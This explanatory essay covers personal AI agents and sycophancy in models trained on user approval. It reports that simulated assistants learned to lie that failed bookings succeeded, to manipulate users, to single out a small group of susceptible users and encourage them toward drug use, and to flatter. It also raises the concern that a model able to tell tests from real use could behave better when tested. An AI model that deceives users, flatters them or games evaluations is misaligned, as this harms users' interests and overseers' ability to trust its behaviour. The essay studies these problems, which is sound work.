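Lazar and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. The agent has to find a few hundred candidates among millions of posts before it can choose between them, and the platforms hold the posts. Running a language model over so much text is expensive. People's instructions may be vague or contradictory, and the posts may contain prompt injections. An agent could avoid the first difficulty by rearranging the posts a platform has already selected, as researchers have done with browser extensions, but the platform would still decide which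 posts the agent could choose from.

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) extend the case from feeds to everything people do online. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, they predict that agents owned by the dominant companies, or by firms trying to replace them, will deepen surveillance and make it harder for people to leave. Their alternative is the "agent advocate", which the user controls and which protects the user's choices. They call for public access to computing power and capable models that no platform owns, open standards that let agents work across services, and regulation that stops platforms from shutting rivals out.

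Part of this already exists in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own machines. It inspired Muse, as Reece recounts. Nat Friedman, a Meta employee, bought hundreds of small Apple computers so that colleagues could try OpenClaw. Its users decide what it remembers and which model it uses, but they also have to install it, secure it and pay for the model. Meta made Muse easy enough for anyone to use and free for most purposes, and millions of people signed up within weeks.

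Meta has promised to meet one of the critics' demands. It planned to introduce a version of Muse later in 2026 that encrypts the user's data and conversations with a key only the user holds, so that Meta can't read them. That would be a major concession from a company that made its fortune from what it knew about its users. It would address surveillance but not loyalty, since the assistant could still favor sellers who pay commissions.

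Cost is probably the largest obstacle. Somebody has to pay for the agent's computing, and sellers are willing to. A user who pays for her own agent can expect more loyalty from it, but Gates's prediction that most people would pay looks doubtful while a capable agent is free. Public funding could help, but it would give governments some influence over the agents, and citizens might not trust their government any more than they trust Meta.

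An agent advocate would also need permission to enter the places where people shop and talk, which Kapoor and colleagues want regulators to secure. In the case against Perplexity, the company faced an order to stay out even though it was well funded and had its customers' consent. A volunteer project would have less money for lawyers. If the law forced every shop to admit every agent, dishonest agents would get in too, so some authority would have to decide which agents deserve access.

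## What happens when AI assistants learn from their users' approval?

An agent that works only for its user can still learn to flatter her if it learns from her approval. ChatGPT users can give a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI has used these ratings in training. This can lead to sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or her interests.

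### How approval enters training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from large amounts of text and trains it on ideal responses written by people or existing models, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The next step is reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

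People can't judge every response a model writes during training, so developers usually train a second program, the reward model, to predict their judgements. It can learn from thumbs-up data, or from pairs of replies in which a rater has picked the better one. With pairs, the reward model typically gives each reply a number r, and training adjusts these numbers to fit the formula

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

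Suppose a user says something false, and 60% of the time raters prefer a reply that agrees with her to one that corrects her. The agreeing reply then gets a reward higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how training can magnify this small difference. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In an idealized version,

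new probability of a reply = old probability × e^(βr) / Z

where β measures how strongly the developer trains the model on the reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the model agreed with the false claim 30% of the time before training, it will agree 39% of the time with β = 1 and 76% with β = 5. A model that nearly always corrected the claim is harder to spoil. If it agreed 1% of the time before, it will agree about 7% of the time with β = 5.

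A developer can't rule this out by checking that corrections get higher rewards on average. Suppose every correction has a reward of 1, while nine in ten agreeing replies have a reward of 0 and the tenth, which is especially charming, has a reward of 4. Agreeing replies then have an average reward of only 0.4. With β = 0.1, agreement falls from 30% to 29%, but with β = 1 it rises to 50%, because training favours the few charming replies. The infuriating articles in the invented newsgroup caused the same problem.

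A thumbs-up is an explicit rating, so in the two-selves model it should be closer to what the reflective self wants than a click is. But a user usually gives it right away, before she has acted on the answer. She also judges only what she can see, so she may approve of a confident answer that is wrong.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see there was a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

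OpenAI first explained the episode in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a second account, on 2 May, it said the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

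The update had done well on OpenAI's sets of test questions, including those about behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required before a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI therefore had only a few testers' impressions to weigh against its users' approval, and it released the update. The trial with users was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up data that had probably helped to cause it.

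Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when trials with users look good. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates. For training, it promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Neither account gives the weight of the thumbs-up signal or compares the model with a version trained without it, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from training on users' approval.

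### Simulated users and real ones

Six months before that update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had simulated the possible effects of such training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Carroll had earlier studied preference shifts in simulated recommender systems. The researchers took a small language model that already had safety training, had other language models play its users and give it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and repeatedly retrained it on this feedback.

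In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. Because users disliked hearing about errors, the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather. In another setting, people described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged them to give in, so the assistant learned to write such replies.

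Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the drugs setting susceptible in this way. The assistant learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged only them. To see why, suppose the 2% approve only of encouragement and everyone else approves only of good advice. An assistant that gives everyone good advice wins the approval of 98% of users, but one that gives each group the response it prefers wins the approval of all of them.

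Two remedies worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. When another model was used to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but then talked people out of travelling. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change in the harmful models, and showed none when only 2% of users were susceptible.

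The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they conceded that one of their four settings was unrealistic. They also described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent, although the results held when they left those descriptions out. The experiment shows that this kind of training can teach an assistant to find and exploit a small group of susceptible users, if such a group exists and rewards bad behaviour.

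Meta has since trained an assistant on the approval of real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the hearts that people can give replies from Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. They trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict which replies would get a heart, and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They then tested three versions of the assistant on the public, with at least a million messages each.

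| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People give hearts to only about one reply in a thousand, so the 28% gain is 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. But the assistant became less helpful by Meta's own measure. It also became more cheerful and began saying goodbye for no reason, because people often give a heart to a friendly farewell. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Maximizing approval can therefore shorten conversations, an effect that maximizing viewing time would not have on visits to a video site.

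The reward model for hearts was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalized the assistant for rightly refusing a request. Meta relied on the other two reward models to correct for this. Han and colleagues compared types of conversation but not types of user, so they couldn't have detected the targeting that Williams and colleagues found.

### How much of the flattery comes from approval?

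Many researchers have blamed sycophancy on training with human preferences, but two papers from the autumn of 2026 cast doubt on this. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human judgements about AI replies. They separated agreement with sound claims from agreement with claims that needed correcting, because agreeing with someone who is right isn't flattery.

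In the HH-RLHF dataset, paid workers picked the more helpful of two replies. They preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable reply in 24.9%. Excluding ties, the split was 59% to 41%, close to the invented example above. But the preference for agreement was strongest where agreement was often appropriate. The gap was about 15 percentage points for valid claims about the user's own actions, and only 3.4 for invalid claims about moral or personal matters.

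For those invalid moral claims, the gap in favor of the more agreeable reply was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies to their own questions. In Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to represent diverse values, the gap was −2.3 points, so people slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. Thumbs-up data, like Chatbot Arena's, comes from people judging replies to their own messages, so it may encourage misplaced agreement more than the average over all three collections suggests.

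In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied when sycophancy appears in training. They ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models, using copies the developers had released from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning but before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

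One model, OLMo 3, was more of an exception. It agreed with users' stated opinions 79.6% of the time after fine-tuning, 81.8% after preference training and 93.5% in its final version. Most of the increase came after the last training stage, which rewarded answers that software could verify as correct. One would not expect this kind of training to encourage flattery.

Earlier evidence conflicts too. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), one group found sycophancy in models before any fine-tuning, but a later test on OpenAI's models did not reproduce the result.

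Yang and colleagues argue that developers' choice of fine-tuning examples may be more responsible than users' preferences. That is plausible for the models they tested, but none of those models learned from the live approval of a product's users, so the results are weak evidence about the GPT-4o update. Users' approval can also affect a model indirectly if its fine-tuning examples are written by existing models, as some are at OpenAI, because those models may pass on what they learned from their own users.

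### What flattery does to people who ask for advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, approved of what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

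Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a quarrel from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, a live experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares those who got approval with those who got disapproval.

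| Experiment | Belief that one was right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, varying the reply's warmth | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined quarrel, varying its supposed author | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | +25% | −10% |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm opinions about them. A warm, human tone made no significant difference to these judgements. Telling people that an AI had written the reply made them trust it less, but didn't significantly change their judgements either. When people wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the others.

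People nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted them more. In the live experiment they also said they were 13% more likely to come back with similar questions. A developer that relied on any of these ratings would have chosen the flattering model.

These results are limited because each person saw only one kind of reply, so nobody chose between them. The experiments also measured people's intentions rather than what they later did, and they compared flattery with disapproval because people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live experiment, nobody could establish who had been in the wrong, so some of the people who became surer of themselves may have been right.

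An assistant can also lose users' approval without expressing disapproval of anyone. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, and 198 others asked for comments on emails they had written. One version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. Two had instructions to flatter, one mildly and the other strongly, and the fourth had no special instructions.

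People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They did not rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary version was already quite agreeable. The version people used had no significant effect on how often they changed their opinions or on the quality of their finished emails. People who talked to the accurate version were more likely to become less confident in their opinions, which could be a benefit on contested subjects.

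### Dependence and companionship

A single conversation can't show whether someone has come to depend on an assistant, and longer studies have given mixed results. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, including Pattie Maes, had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Those who used it more reported more loneliness and emotional dependence, and less contact with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues found in experiments that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person.

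Neither project tested whether training on approval makes people more dependent. Meta's trial gives some reason for concern, because hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. People may become attached to an assistant in these conversations, and a developer that maximizes hearts has an incentive to make it more endearing in them. A lonely person might benefit from a warmer assistant or might start to avoid her friends, and she could give it the same number of hearts either way.

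In October 2025 OpenAI added a set of tests for replies that violate its policies on unhealthy emotional dependence, such as one that encourages a user to prefer the assistant to her family. Because the tests cover only the assistant's replies, they can't show whether its users become less dependent over several months.

### Remedies and their side effects

The simplest remedy is to add a few lines of text instructing the model to put accuracy first. On one test, this instruction reduced how often GPT-5.4-mini agreed with users' stated views from 71.7% to 54.8%. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the instruction raised the model's accuracy from 59.6% to 81.9%. But Naveed and Fain's participants liked the result less, so a company that tested the instruction by asking users to rate it might well remove it.

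Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward for agreeing with false claims by just enough that training can't make such agreement more common. In the example with a 60% preference, the penalty would be 0.41, and the model would still agree 30% of the time after training. The method needs a way to recognize false claims. It also leaves in place any sycophancy the model had before this training. Yang and colleagues found that this was most of the sycophancy in the models they tested, and they recommend choosing better data from the earliest stages of training onwards.

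Newer models score lower for sycophancy on their developers' own tests. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, which collects published results, gives GPT-4o a score of 14.5, compared with 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model of 2025 and 4 for the version that reasons before it answers. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* reports that sycophantic replies fell by 69% among free users and 75% among subscribers in early trials with real users. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and encouraging delusions.

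In June 2026 Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" on sycophancy over its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. "Wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging or moralizing, had become slightly more common. Sonnet 5 could also largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic had so far found that this ability had only modest effects on the model's behaviour, but a model that can detect a test could do better on it than it does with users. Each of these companies uses its own tests, so their scores aren't comparable.

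*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that methods for stopping a model from simply agreeing with its users can also stop it from changing its answer when a user gives it a good reason. A useful test of these methods therefore has to include cases where the user is right.

Personalization may work against all of these remedies. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI offered people more control over ChatGPT's personality as part of the solution, which a user could use to ask for blunt criticism. But when Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a description of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. Assistants that remember their users, such as ChatGPT and Muse, always have such a description available.

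### Does retention shape training?

At Meta, retention has influenced the choice of what to train on. Han and colleagues measured how several kinds of feedback correlated with whether new users were still active in their second week. When the share of replies that got a heart on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the user's odds of staying were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This was one reason they trained on hearts, and they suggested exploring retention itself as a signal in future. The correlation doesn't show that getting more hearts makes people stay, since people who already like an assistant may both give hearts and stay.

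Chai Research, a smaller company that runs an app for chatting with AI characters, went further. In 2023 its researchers described a reward model trained on signs of engagement. The chatbot wrote several replies, and the reward model picked the one most likely to keep the user talking. Shapira and colleagues show that picking the best of several replies can increase sycophancy much as training does.

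OpenAI says it doesn't optimize for time spent, but it looks at "usage patterns" along with thumbs-up data when it tests a new version of ChatGPT on some users. Usage could therefore influence the model even if no reward signal in training included it. A company that repeatedly trains five versions and releases the one people return to most is selecting for retention. OpenAI has not said how much usage counts in its release decisions, and its accounts of the GPT-4o episode don't explain how it measures long-term satisfaction.
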